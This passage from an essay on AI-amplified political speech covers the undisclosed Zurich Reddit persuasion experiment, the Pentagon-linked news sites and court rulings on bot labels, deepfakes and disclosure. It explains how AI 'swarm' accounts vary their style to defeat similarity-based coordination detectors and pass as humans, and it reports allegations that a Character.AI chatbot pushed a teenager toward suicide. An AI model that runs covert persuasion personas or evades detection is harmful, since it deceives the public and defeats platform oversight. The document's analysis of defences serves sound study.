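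The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators published a notice on April 26, which is preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would not have allowed the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that forum members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people.

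Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, promised "formal legal demands", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and said it had no power to stop publication. The researchers then apologised, dropped their plan to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

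Hardly anyone objected that a university was behind the accounts, and its ethics committee had approved the study. Critics did object to the profiling and the lack of consent, which are separate wrongs from the fake identities. The moderators compared the study with one by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, and they considered OpenAI's design more ethical. They did not criticize OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in the results, because it had deceived none of their members.

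### Why AI accounts defeat detection by similarity

If users cannot recognise such accounts, platforms have to, and this is becoming harder. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Strangers rarely post the same link in the same words within seconds of each other, so a group of accounts that keeps doing so probably has a single operator. The method caught older botnets because copying posts was the easiest way to run many accounts.

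Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The accounts adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Each persona can have its own slang, photograph and posting rhythm, so the accounts can look unrelated. Their shared goal remains visible, but genuine movements also have shared goals, and real protests often start suddenly.

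X's ban on posting "substantially similar" content from several accounts therefore has the same weakness as the federal definition of a telephone bank. Its ban on fake personas still covers Lakeshore Action's 500 accounts, if X can find them.

The paper's main concern is false consensus. A crowd's combined judgement is useful only when its members judge independently, and the members of a swarm only appear to. This part of the paper is largely a forecast. The Zurich accounts show that AI commenters can pass as individuals, but they left 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so they almost never appeared together and did not test whether a fake crowd works. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, the paper's own example from before generative AI, is also reassuring, because it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content.

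Schroeder and colleagues aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, though they do not expect any defence to be foolproof. They want platforms to scan continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, and to test their detectors against simulated swarms. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from probable swarm accounts. Platforms would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, give independent researchers access to data, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. An international network of universities and civil society groups would pool the evidence and publish reports on verified incidents.

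They also propose stronger proof that a human runs an account, but acknowledge the drawbacks. Millions of people lack identity documents, operators can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may depend on anonymity. Their preferred compromise lets people prove to a verifier that they are human while posting without a public name. To enforce these rules, they suggest cutting uncooperative platforms off from advertising markets or app stores, because platforms earn money from engagement figures that fake accounts inflate.

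### The Pentagon's move to advertisements

A sponsor can also stop using fake personas without becoming much more open. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the analysis firm Graphika published a study linking the Pentagon to well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for manipulation. The accounts used AI-generated profile photos and front media outlets, and almost nobody engaged with them. A month later, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine online work. According to Renée DiResta, a co-author of the study, the concern was that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

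In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) traced what appears to be the successor. The Intercept had found two news sites linked to the Pentagon, and she confirmed a network of seven, publishing in languages from Arabic to Tagalog. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the military's original foreign-language sites, runs Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta cautions that this does not prove who directs their content. Two of the sites describe themselves as publicly funded by the US government, whereas earlier ones named the military's Central Command.

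The new network seems to buy its audience. Its main X accounts collected more than 67 million views, over 56 million of them on the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a site aimed at Latin America. That account got its views from 227 posts, while an English-language counterpart with similar material got 2,426 views from 135 posts. About 70 percent of the Entorno Diario articles that DiResta recovered mention China, and none appeared to portray Chinese involvement favourably. The facts were mostly sound, though, and a check of 42 promoted articles found one major error.

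Readers sensed that something was wrong and asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether particular claims were true. One wanted to know who was paying to advertise a post. Grok assessed the claims, but none of the replies DiResta reviewed mentioned the American funding. She found only one user who identified it.

The operation apparently stopped inventing people to spread its material, so the main objection from 2022 no longer applies. Meta flagged several of the advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer. If concealment means only fake accounts and false numbers, most of the rest is acceptable, although readers still couldn't tell who was paying. Defenders of this view can widen concealment to include hiding the source of the money, but then they are asking for much the same thing as people who want payers named.

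### The Digital Services Act

DiResta could connect the contractor to the sites because Google lets anyone look up who is advertising. Meta offers a similar service, but X has no comprehensive one. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep every advertisement in a searchable archive until a year after it last ran. The archive must show on whose behalf each advertisement appeared, who paid for it if that was someone else, and the main criteria used to target it.

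The same companies must assess every year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through inauthentic use and automated exploitation. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An outside auditor checks their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, including coordinated manipulation, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's advertising archive lacked basic information, such as who had paid for an ad, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. It also found that X itself misled users about who was speaking, by selling "verified" checkmarks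 without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by making binding commitments to improve it.

The archives cover only advertisements, so Lakeshore Action's 500 accounts would not appear in them. The risk duties do cover such accounts, but they apply to the platform, and the Act does not penalise the sponsor.

### Private rules and absent sponsors

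Critics point out that a platform's rules bind only its users. "John with Friends for Peace" sent his texts over phone networks, and the Hanover Institute publishes on its own website, so Meta's and X's rules don't apply to them. A company can also rewrite its rules at any time, as Meta did when it dropped its clause on government operations.

Enforcement can also look arbitrary. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, said X's core value was "an authentic pulse on humanity" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). A month later, X began helping brands build their own automated accounts (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, 2026). The two decisions are consistent if the brands' bots disclose that they are automated. But X alone decides which AI reply bots to approve,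 and its automation rules give no criteria for approval.

X's newer measures do not show who is speaking either. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that suspected bots must now submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and that a check asking users to wave at the camera is due to follow. These tests show that a human is present but not whose opinions the account expresses, and a bot farm could pay people to wave. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X has also begun testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated. Such a label could be applied to a sincere user who had AI help with her English and miss a paid human troll.

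Defenders reply that platforms hold evidence no regulator routinely sees, such as which accounts share a device, and can act on it within hours. Suspending an account also takes away the sponsor's audience, which may be what a covert sponsor values most. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so X can ban fake personas that Congress might struggle to outlaw. Outside audits and access for researchers could expose uneven enforcement, and European law already requires both for the largest platforms.

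These responses leave the sponsor unpunished. The operators of the 200,000 accounts on X lost some accounts, which cost little to replace when software fills in the profiles. In the Zurich case, the principal investigator received a formal warning, but from the university, after the researchers had told the moderators who they were.

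## The view that speakers may stay unnamed: free-speech objections

Meta can delete an account for hiding who runs it, but Congress and the states have much less freedom to act against concealment. American courts have protected anonymous political speech since around 1960, and people who value that protection object to laws that would require sponsors of AI-amplified speech to identify themselves.

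People who hold this view think first of speakers with something to lose. Suppose a nurse believes her hospital is misleading voters about a bond measure. She posts under an invented name, and because she works nights and writes slowly, she has a chatbot turn her notes into posts and answer readers' questions. Readers can check her figures against the hospital's published accounts without knowing who she is. If the law made her sign the posts, she would probably stop for fear of losing her job. The hospital has a communications department and nothing to fear from using its own name, so it would sign and carry on.

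A compulsory notice also changes what someone says, even when the notice is true. If a satirist has to open her fake campaign advertisement with a warning that it is fake, she loses the effect she wanted. A rule with unclear limits does the most harm to people without lawyers, who may stay quiet rather than find out whether it covers them.

### Leaflets, advertisements and donor lists

Judges usually apply one of two tests to laws of this kind. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Exacting scrutiny, the usual test for disclosure rules, requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest.

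The modern cases begin with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which Alabama's attorney general demanded the civil rights organisation's membership list. Reason's *The Supreme Court Protected Donor Privacy. The IRS Didn't Get the Memo* (2026) calls this a blatant attempt to discourage southerners from supporting the organisation. The Supreme Court blocked the demand but distinguished earlier cases in which it had allowed such demands. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that this let governments claim their own demands were different from Alabama's.

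*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is the leading case on unsigned messages. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". After a school official complained, the state fined her $100, because Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. The Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. It treated leaving out a name as an editorial choice like any other, and thought an unknown private citizen's name would do little to help readers judge her argument. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, noting that every state except California had a similar law.

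The Court distinguished McIntyre, who acted independently with modest means, from candidates and their organised supporters. *Citizens United* (2010) dealt with an organised speaker, a conservative group that wanted to advertise its film about Hillary Clinton on television without saying who had paid. The Court upheld the disclaimer requirement because it told voters who was speaking and did not stop anyone from speaking. The group had named its donors for years and could point to no reprisals against them. A group that could show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment might win an exemption.

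Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter on that point, thought the exemption would come too late. He described how opponents of California's 2008 ballot measure against same-sex marriage took the names of its donors from public reports and published maps of their homes and businesses. Some supporters of the measure received death threats.

California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors, in confidence, to help detect fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but investigators had hardly ever used the lists. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, holding that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose even under exacting scrutiny.

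These rulings protect donors' names that California would have kept confidential, yet allow the government to require a sponsor's name in a television advertisement. The interests behind the two rules explain much of the difference. Television viewers could use the name to judge the advertisement, while the charity lists mainly saved investigators from having to ask for them. McIntyre's name would also have gone to voters, but the Court thought it would tell them very little. The meaning of "exacting" has also changed, since the *McIntyre* Court used the word for a test close to strict scrutiny.

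A texting bot's opening message resembles McIntyre's leaflet because both are a few lines of text that a stranger receives without asking. But the bot's sponsor is usually much more like Citizens United than McIntyre. The precedents favour requiring a group like the one behind the Wisconsin texts to include a notice naming whoever paid, and exempting the nurse.

### Two Supreme Court rulings in 2026

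The Court returned to donor names in a case brought by First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based nonprofit in New Jersey. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed information that included its donors' identities. Lower courts dismissed the group's challenge because no state court had yet ordered it to hand anything over. On April 29, 2026, the justices unanimously reversed (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections, Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that the Court found that the demand itself injured the group, since supporters may withdraw as soon as they learn that the government wants their names.

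Cindy Crawford, a lawyer at the foundation that won the 2021 case, expects the ruling to stop states from using procedure to delay such challenges (*9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association*). But the decision settled only whether the group could sue in federal court, as King & Spalding notes in *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey may still be able to justify its subpoena.

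Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court praised disclosure in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), in which six justices struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government had less restrictive tools against corruption, including the reports that parties and candidates must file. Quoting an earlier case, he said the internet made disclosure a "particularly effective means of arming the voting public with information".

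The passage does not decide whether a disclosure rule would be upheld, because none was at issue. But the same justices would now find it harder to treat campaign disclosure as a serious burden, because they have relied on it as the milder alternative to spending limits. The reasoning also depends on someone enforcing the reporting rules, and the FEC had lacked a quorum for 14 months when the Court ruled. Kavanaugh responded to complaints of weak enforcement when discussing the related rules on earmarked donations. He said they were a matter for the executive branch and no excuse for restricting speech.

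### Laws that make bots identify themselves

A duty to disclose that a speaker is a machine seems to threaten anonymity less, because the notice need not name anyone. The best-known law of this kind, which California passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity with the intent to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose that the bot is a bot are not liable. The law applies to websites and apps with at least ten million monthly visitors in the United States, so it may not cover a bot that texts voters directly.

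Lakeshore Action, the imaginary super PAC with 500 automated accounts, could comply with the law by labeling each account as a bot, without naming itself as the sponsor. It might not even need the labels, because a violation requires an intent to deceive people about the content as well as the speaker. An account that posed as a farmer but shared only accurate facts could therefore avoid violating the law.

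The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed an earlier, much broader version of the bill. That version would have applied to all bots and made platforms investigate accounts that users reported as bots. EFF warned that people would report human opponents, who might then have to reveal their identities to prove they were human. It also pointed out that people use bots for poetry, jokes and political criticism. Legislators removed the platform duties and narrowed the bill to sales and elections before passing it.

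Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo developed the constitutional objection in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They accepted that a bot label neither censors a message nor names its author, but argued that enforcing a labelling law may unmask anonymous people. If the state suspects that an unlabelled account is a bot, it has to find out who or what is behind it. Lamo and Calo also thought such laws fitted their stated aims poorly and could give private companies and other governments a framework for censorship. They regarded bots as a new and varied medium, and worried that lawmakers were judging the whole medium by its worst uses.

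The enforcement argument is the best of these objections, and language models have strengthened it. AI accounts can no longer be identified by repetitive posts, so proving that an account is a bot will more often require records of who runs it. The objection that labels fit their aim poorly is weaker in elections, where a voter who is arguing with software has an obvious use for knowing that.

### What the courts said about California and Hawaii

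Courts have ruled on laws against deepfakes, but not yet on a law requiring AI systems to name their sponsors. The deepfake cases still matter for attribution because judges had to decide how freely a state may force people to label political speech.

California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" audio or video that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Any recipient could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody.

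Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law alongside the satirical website the Babylon Bee and another content creator. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by topic, punished fakes that hurt candidates but not those that flattered them, and treated broadcasters and candidates more leniently than satirists.

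The judge agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but the state lost because it had not shown that narrower measures would fail. The measures he mentioned were existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright, a ban limited to false statements about when and where to vote, letting only harmed candidates sue, and public education. He also found the law too vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

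California had asked the judge to assess the satire notice under the lighter test for campaign finance disclosure. He refused, partly because satire is creative work and a notice of the required size would often fill the screen. "[A] mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," he wrote. His broader reason was that strict scrutiny applies to any transparency law that compels non-commercial speech. He based this on a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about reports that California demanded from social media companies.

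That broader reason is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*, where the Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny to a notice on a political advertisement. The case still governs "paid for by" lines in campaigns. A western state that wanted to require bots to name their sponsors when arguing about vaccines or a power line could not count on courts applying that lighter test.

Hawaii's Act 191 failed for similar reasons. It prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive digital depictions of people in election advertisements from February of each election year until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but distribution intended to cause violence was a felony. Distributors could protect themselves by including a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text. Videos had to show the disclaimer throughout, and edited images or recordings had to cite their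 original sources.

The Babylon Bee sued again, this time with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. She wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". She told the court she would not add a disclaimer, so she would not post them. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii accepted this self-censorship as an injury and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, three days before it was due to take effect again.

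The state's expert weakened the case for a ban by agreeing that better media literacy would help voters recognise political deepfakes, and objecting mainly that teaching it would take more resources. Judge Shanlyn Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The law's breadth also counted against it. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it extended to a private message seen by only one person. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an excessively broad law.

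Both judges considered labels that describe content, on messages whose authors were often well known. Viewers of a Babylon Bee video, for example, already know who published it. A notice naming the payer adds a fact that the audience lacks. It also does less damage to a joke, though it may do more harm to a speaker who has reason to hide.

### Minnesota, Arizona and the platform law

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's criminal ban on election deepfakes is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked a federal judge to suspend the law, and in January 2025 she refused. She thought Kohls had no standing because the law did not reach labelled parody like his, and Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. She also threw out a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited articles that a chatbot had invented. X sued over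 the law that April, arguing among other things that the threat of prosecution would push platforms to remove lawful political posts.

Kohls therefore had standing in California but not in Minnesota, for much the same work. Satirists get standing by arguing that people might believe their work, and the California judge found that ordinary people had mistaken such videos for real ones, so the law covered them.

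California's separate law on platforms, AB 2655, was struck down in August 2025, the same month as AB 2839. It would have required social media companies to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. The state's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026.

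National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) recommends Arizona's laws as the constitutional alternative. One requires creators of "deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes" of candidates to disclose the use of AI during the 90 days before an election, and exempts satire and parody. The fine is $10 a day for the first fifteen days and $25 a day after that. The other lets people sue over digital impersonations of themselves, mainly to have a court declare the material fake. Judges must decide emergency requests within two business days.

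The Arizona laws avoid several of the features that defeated California's in court. Strangers cannot sue, satirists need no notice, and a candidate can get a quick declaration, which helps more than damages years later. However, the article cites no ruling that upholds the laws, and Arizona is also in the Ninth Circuit, where courts may apply strict scrutiny to a compelled label. The fines are also too small to deter anyone with money. A super PAC that ran an unlabelled deepfake for the last two weeks of a campaign would owe $140.

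The article also describes the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, in which supporters of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, made AI videos of him as a Jedi and as Batman confronting a Joker-like Mayor Karen Bass. A third California law, AB 2355, requires AI labels on advertisements by political committees, but it did not apply to these videos because individuals made them. Anyone who wants to protect the modern McIntyre should probably consider that the right result, even though some of these individuals now reach a larger audience than committees do.

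### The case against a federal AI rule

The fullest arguments on this side came in response to a rule that Public Citizen asked the FEC to adopt in 2023. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposes most campaign finance regulation, told the FEC that the agency had no authority over defamation and that the rule would require it to judge whether a fake was "damaging" to a candidate.

The institute's examples show how hard it would be to tell whether an imitation damaged a candidate. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, had released a chatbot that imitated him and answered questions about his policies. A wrong answer about a policy might or might not have damaged him. The New Hampshire robocall imitated President Biden, whose party had refused to sanction the primary, so the institute doubted that anyone could say whether telling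 Democrats to stay home hurt him.

It also doubted that the commissioners could recognise a joke. The musician Kid Rock issued materials that seemed to launch a Senate campaign and later said they were a parody to promote his concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the case, while the agency's lawyers and another commissioner treated the campaign as real. The commissioners also deadlocked 3–3 over committees whose acronyms spelled "ASS PAC" and "TROLL" before voting 4–2 to dismiss.

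Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC, voted with the majority against a new rule. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he argued that generative AI helps speakers who cannot afford professional staff or expensive equipment, and that a complicated rule would burden them most. He also noted that political forgery is old. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former Communist leader, and Tydings lost his seat.

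Much of this is persuasive against a rule on deceptive content, but it has less force against a rule on naming sponsors. Asking who paid for a message doesn't require deciding whether it is damaging or funny. Cooksey himself quoted the Supreme Court's view that disclosure is less restrictive than broader regulation, and he observed that the FEC generally finds no violation when a proper disclaimer identifies the source. In September 2024 he also argued from the premise that campaigns had made little use of AI, which was no longer true by the 2026 midterms.

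The federal government has since moved against state rules as well. In January 2026 the attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force, which President Trump had ordered the month before, to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers unconstitutional, pre-empted by federal law or otherwise unlawful. Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A state law requiring campaigns to label their bots could fit that description, although the order seems aimed mainly at regulation of AI companies.

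### How many people disclosure deters

Objections to disclosure depend partly on the factual claim that people who would otherwise speak or give money don't when the law requires their names. According to the National Association for Public Defense, donors to First Choice in the New Jersey case signed declarations that they would have been less likely to give had they known their identities might become public. These statements appear sincere, but they come from people who want their side to win, and they describe only what donors think they would have done.

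Donation records suggest that public disclosure deters few donors. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer, in *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016), followed individual contributors in state elections from 2000 to 2008, when some states made donations easier for the public to see. They estimated that each candidate lost, on average, less than one donor as a result. They found no larger effect on small donors or on people with unusual views.

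The average effect of disclosure can hide its effect on the people anonymity is supposed to protect. For *Partisan Interactions* (2017), Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Guillermo Cruces sent letters to 92,000 people who had contributed to presidential campaigns in 2012, randomly varying how visible the letters made those contributions seem to neighbours. When their gifts seemed more visible, supporters of the locally dominant party gave more and supporters of the local minority gave less. Similarly, in Raymond La Raja's survey experiment, *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2014), the people who pulled back from giving were mainly those whose friends and relatives disagreed with them.

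Disclosure therefore seems to deter few people overall, and those it does deter tend to be in a local minority. But the studies have limited bearing on AI-amplified speech, because they cover donors, whose names appear in a database, and not speakers who must put a name on each message. Someone with a hostile employer might mind naming themselves on each message much more than being listed in a database.

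### Scale, thresholds and confidential filing

Supporters of attribution answer that automation gives sponsors more power than McIntyre had. She reached a roomful of people, with help from her son and a friend. When a sponsor's system argues privately with a hundred thousand voters, they argue, the public has a stronger interest in knowing who the sponsor is. The argument works well for sponsors who pay for that reach, but cheap software lets people without much money reach large audiences too. The nurse's chatbot might answer ten thousand strangers in a week for the price of a subscription, without making her any less vulnerable as an employee.

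Thresholds could protect her if lawmakers choose the right measure. A threshold based on the number of messages would cover her as soon as her posts became popular, while one based on spending would exempt her and still cover the super PAC. The existing $250 threshold for reporting independent campaign spending would be too low for a rule about AI, because several subscriptions could exceed it within a few months. A threshold of several thousand dollars, perhaps combined with a requirement that someone was paid to run the system, would exempt most volunteers and small groups. It would also exempt a rich person with technical skills who runs a bot farm from home.

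The remaining proposal is to let sponsors file their names confidentially with a public body, which would reveal them only if a message broke the law. The nurse could then remain anonymous to her employer. The obvious obstacle is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*. California had promised to keep the charity lists secret, yet the foundation found nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on the attorney general's website. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* (2025) argues that private information is not safe with the government and that New Jersey's subpoenas to First Choice looked like retaliation for the group's opinions. A confidential file would not reassure speakers who fear the officials holding it.

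Confidential filing also has a legal weakness. The Court upheld disclaimers in *Citizens United* because voters could use the information, but voters would not see a confidential filing. The government would have to argue that the filings help investigators, and that interest was not enough to save California's requirement that charities disclose their donors. A narrower rule would have a better chance of being upheld. California collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely looked at them, whereas a rule could cover only those who pay for automated political messages above a high threshold.

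A private verifier might instead hold the names, as Campaign Verify does for political texting, and release them, even to officials, only under a court order. But a law requiring people to use the verifier would still be a government demand for their names, and after *First Choice* they could probably challenge it in federal court immediately.

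## The view that AI output is nobody's speech

A sponsor can claim a constitutional right to stay unnamed only if what it sponsors is speech. Several American legal scholars argue that text composed by a language model is not, because speech needs someone with something to say and nobody chose the words of a chatbot's reply. If they are right, the nurse who let a chatbot answer her readers has no free speech claim of her own in its answers, and a super PAC has none in the replies of its texting bot. But words that are nobody's speech can hardly be the sponsor's, so the argument that denies a sponsor protection may also help it avoid attribution.

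### Salib's search for a speaker

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) considers everyone who might be the speaker of a model's output and rejects them all. He is mainly concerned with safety rules, such as limits on models that could help someone make a chemical weapon. He starts from the premise that the First Amendment protects communication by those who hold First Amendment rights, so a court has to ask whose speech something is as well as whether it is speech.

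Developers fail Salib's test because they have no particular message. The designer of a video game about a totalitarian border post designs it to convey her opinion of totalitarianism, but the developers of a general-purpose model want it to discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. Training does shape a model's values and manners, but Salib compares this to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes this as the mother's opinion of Jennifer.

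On this view, the person who types a request isn't the speaker either. Salib asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine Alfredo and got one that mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe leaves out. The mistake wasn't his, because he had only asked for a poem and read it. The model itself might be the speaker, but it has no constitutional rights, just as a Belgian in Belgium has none under the U.S. Constitution. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of them said something, the company can't claim it as its own speech.

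Salib makes an exception for words that a person adopts. Someone who asks a model for a political slogan, reads it and posts it has made it her own speech. He also accepts that people spoke through the simpler bots that were common on Twitter around 2019. The owner of a bot that reposted praise of Donald Trump chose the message and made sure the bot kept to it, even though she did not choose the wording of each post.

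That second exception matters a great deal for campaign bots. Salib thought a generative model would be a strange tool for anyone with a fixed message, since simpler chatbots cost less and stray from the message less. But by 2026 vendors were selling campaigns language models for this purpose, and a sponsor can rent one without building it. Such a sponsor is much more like the owner of the Trump bot than like the developer, who has no message, or the person typing requests, who is the voter.

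Salib could answer that a language model still strays onto subjects where the sponsor has no view. That is true, but then whether the output is anyone's speech depends on how tightly the sponsor controls the bot, and perhaps on the individual reply. A bot conveys a message that someone chose when it explains a candidate's position on school funding from the campaign's own notes, but probably not when the voter changes the subject to her sick dog.

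### Speech certainty

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. He may choose his words badly or be misunderstood, but he can identify the words. Austin and Levy found this assumption in eighteenth-century dictionaries, such as Samuel Johnson's, which defined speech as "the power of expressing thoughts by words". They also found it in the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, because a censor could review only what someone had already put on paper.

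Their other premise is that programmers can't be certain what a machine learning system will produce. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a machine learning system gets its rules from gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's predictions fit its training examples. Nobody can fully explain the rules that result.

Austin and Levy illustrate the difference with two imaginary social networks that accept only photographs of plums. One programmer writes a rule to publish any image that is at least 70 percent purple. Her rule is right 78 percent of the time and lets in some eggplants. The other programmer trains a model that is right 88 percent of the time. Austin and Levy treat the first feed as its programmer's speech, because the computer follows her rule exactly. They say the second is no one's speech, although it comes closer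 to what its programmer wanted.

The example exposes a weakness, since the first programmer doesn't know which photographs will appear either; she knows only her rule. Austin and Levy treat a 1792 dice game that composed music at random the same way, because its inventor wrote the rules, though he could not have known which tune a player would roll. In practice, their test seems to be whether a person wrote the rules, which differs from whether the speaker knew his words.

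Their article is about algorithms that rank and remove posts, but its reasoning also covers chatbots. The bot's replies fail their test, while the instructions and opening message that a campaign worker wrote pass it. Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, proposed a simpler ground for much the same result, that model output lacks protection when the model generates it because the model isn't human. He added that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without some connection to a user or receiver. A texting bot always has a receiver, so its replies have a better chance of protection under his version. According to Lawfare, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models produce no speech because they do not intend to communicate anything.

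### Replicants and talking cats

The idea that a machine's words can stop being the speech of the people who built it predates ChatGPT. In *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, whose title borrows the film *Blade Runner*'s term for artificial people, Lessig (2021) describes a continuum from a beginner's program that prints "Hello world!" to artificial intelligence. The first program's output clearly belongs to its coder, but Lessig thinks this stops being true at some point along the continuum.

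His next premise is that a nonhuman speaker has no strong claim of its own. If replicants resemble animals, there is already law on the question, because a federal appeals court remarked in 1983 that a talking cat, whose owners collected money for its performances, was not a person under the Bill of Rights.

Unlike Salib, Lessig does not think that existing law reliably leads to this result. Courts have often protected speech regardless of its source, and he warned that applying ordinary doctrine to machines without reflection could have profound consequences for democracy. He therefore wants judges to rethink the doctrine. This position is more candid than claiming that existing law already held the answer, but it is easier for a court to reject. Austin and Levy propose speech certainty as the missing point on Lessig's continuum.

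### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge faced the question in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. Setzer had been talking to a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app's chatbots pushed him to kill himself. She sued its developer, Character Technologies, and Google, where the company's founders had worked on the underlying technology.

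The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. They compared conversations on the app to a player's exchanges with video game characters, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courts have long treated games as their makers' speech, and similar defences had defeated lawsuits against other media.

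On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, dismissing only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* gives her reasons). She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) reported that she had rejected the argument "at least for now".

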